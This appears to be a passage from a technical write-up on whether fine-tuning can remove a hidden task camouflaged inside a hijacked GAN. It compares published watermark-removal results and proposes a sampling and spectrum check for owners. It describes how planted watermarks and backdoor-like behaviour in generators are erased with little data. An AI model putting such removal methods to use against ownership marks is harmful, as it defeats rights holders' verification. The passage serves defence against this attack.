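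Fine-tuning the existing generator on clean images would take much less compute. It should work if the owner continues normal GAN training, because camouflaged images would then appear only among the generator's outputs. The discriminator can learn to treat the altered pixels as a sign of a fake, so the generator has to stop producing them.

Watermark removal provides the closest evidence. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) reports that about 100 steps of fine-tuning on FFHQ removed two earlier kinds of watermark from StyleGAN v2. More than 80% of the bits in the study's own watermark were still correct after about 5,000 steps. But its designers had made it resistant by training the generator to keep the watermark when its weights changed at random. Neeko's attacker can't do that, because they don't control training.

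*PTW* removed watermarks with only 200 clean photographs. The method first finds a latent vector that approximately reproduces each photograph, then adjusts the generator until its outputs for those vectors match the photographs more closely. FID barely changed for StyleGAN v2 (from 5.40 to 5.47) or StyleGAN v3 (from 6.61 to 6.65).

This shortcut could well fail on a hijacked GAN. The watermark was present throughout the latent space, so adjusting the generator at 200 points could remove it everywhere. But camouflaged images seem to occupy their own region, and clean photographs would probably lead to vectors outside it, where the generator already works correctly. The method also compares images by visual similarity, which may not penalise isolated altered pixels enough. Normal GAN training is a better choice because it draws latent vectors from the whole space, including the camouflaged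 region.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack* (2021) reports a counterexample in which a watermark built into a DCGAN was still recognisable after fine-tuning, with a quality score of 0.92, although the generator's own image quality got worse. However, *PTW* describes such watermarks as backdoors that appear only for certain latent vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning would rarely use those vectors, whereas it would constantly encounter Neeko's camouflaged outputs.

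Fine-tuning seems likely to weaken the hidden task and may remove it, but Chu and colleagues don't report trying it. Their camouflage may be harder to remove than the watermarks in *PTW*, because their generators learned it over a full training run, while *PTW* added its watermarks to finished generators. An owner who fine-tunes should repeat the sampling test with at least 299 images at the setting that revealed the attack. If none contains a hidden picture, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs still have one that a person would recognise. Fainter traces might remain, so it is also worth comparing the spectra before and after fine-tuning. If either check still shows the pattern, the owner should retrain from scratch.
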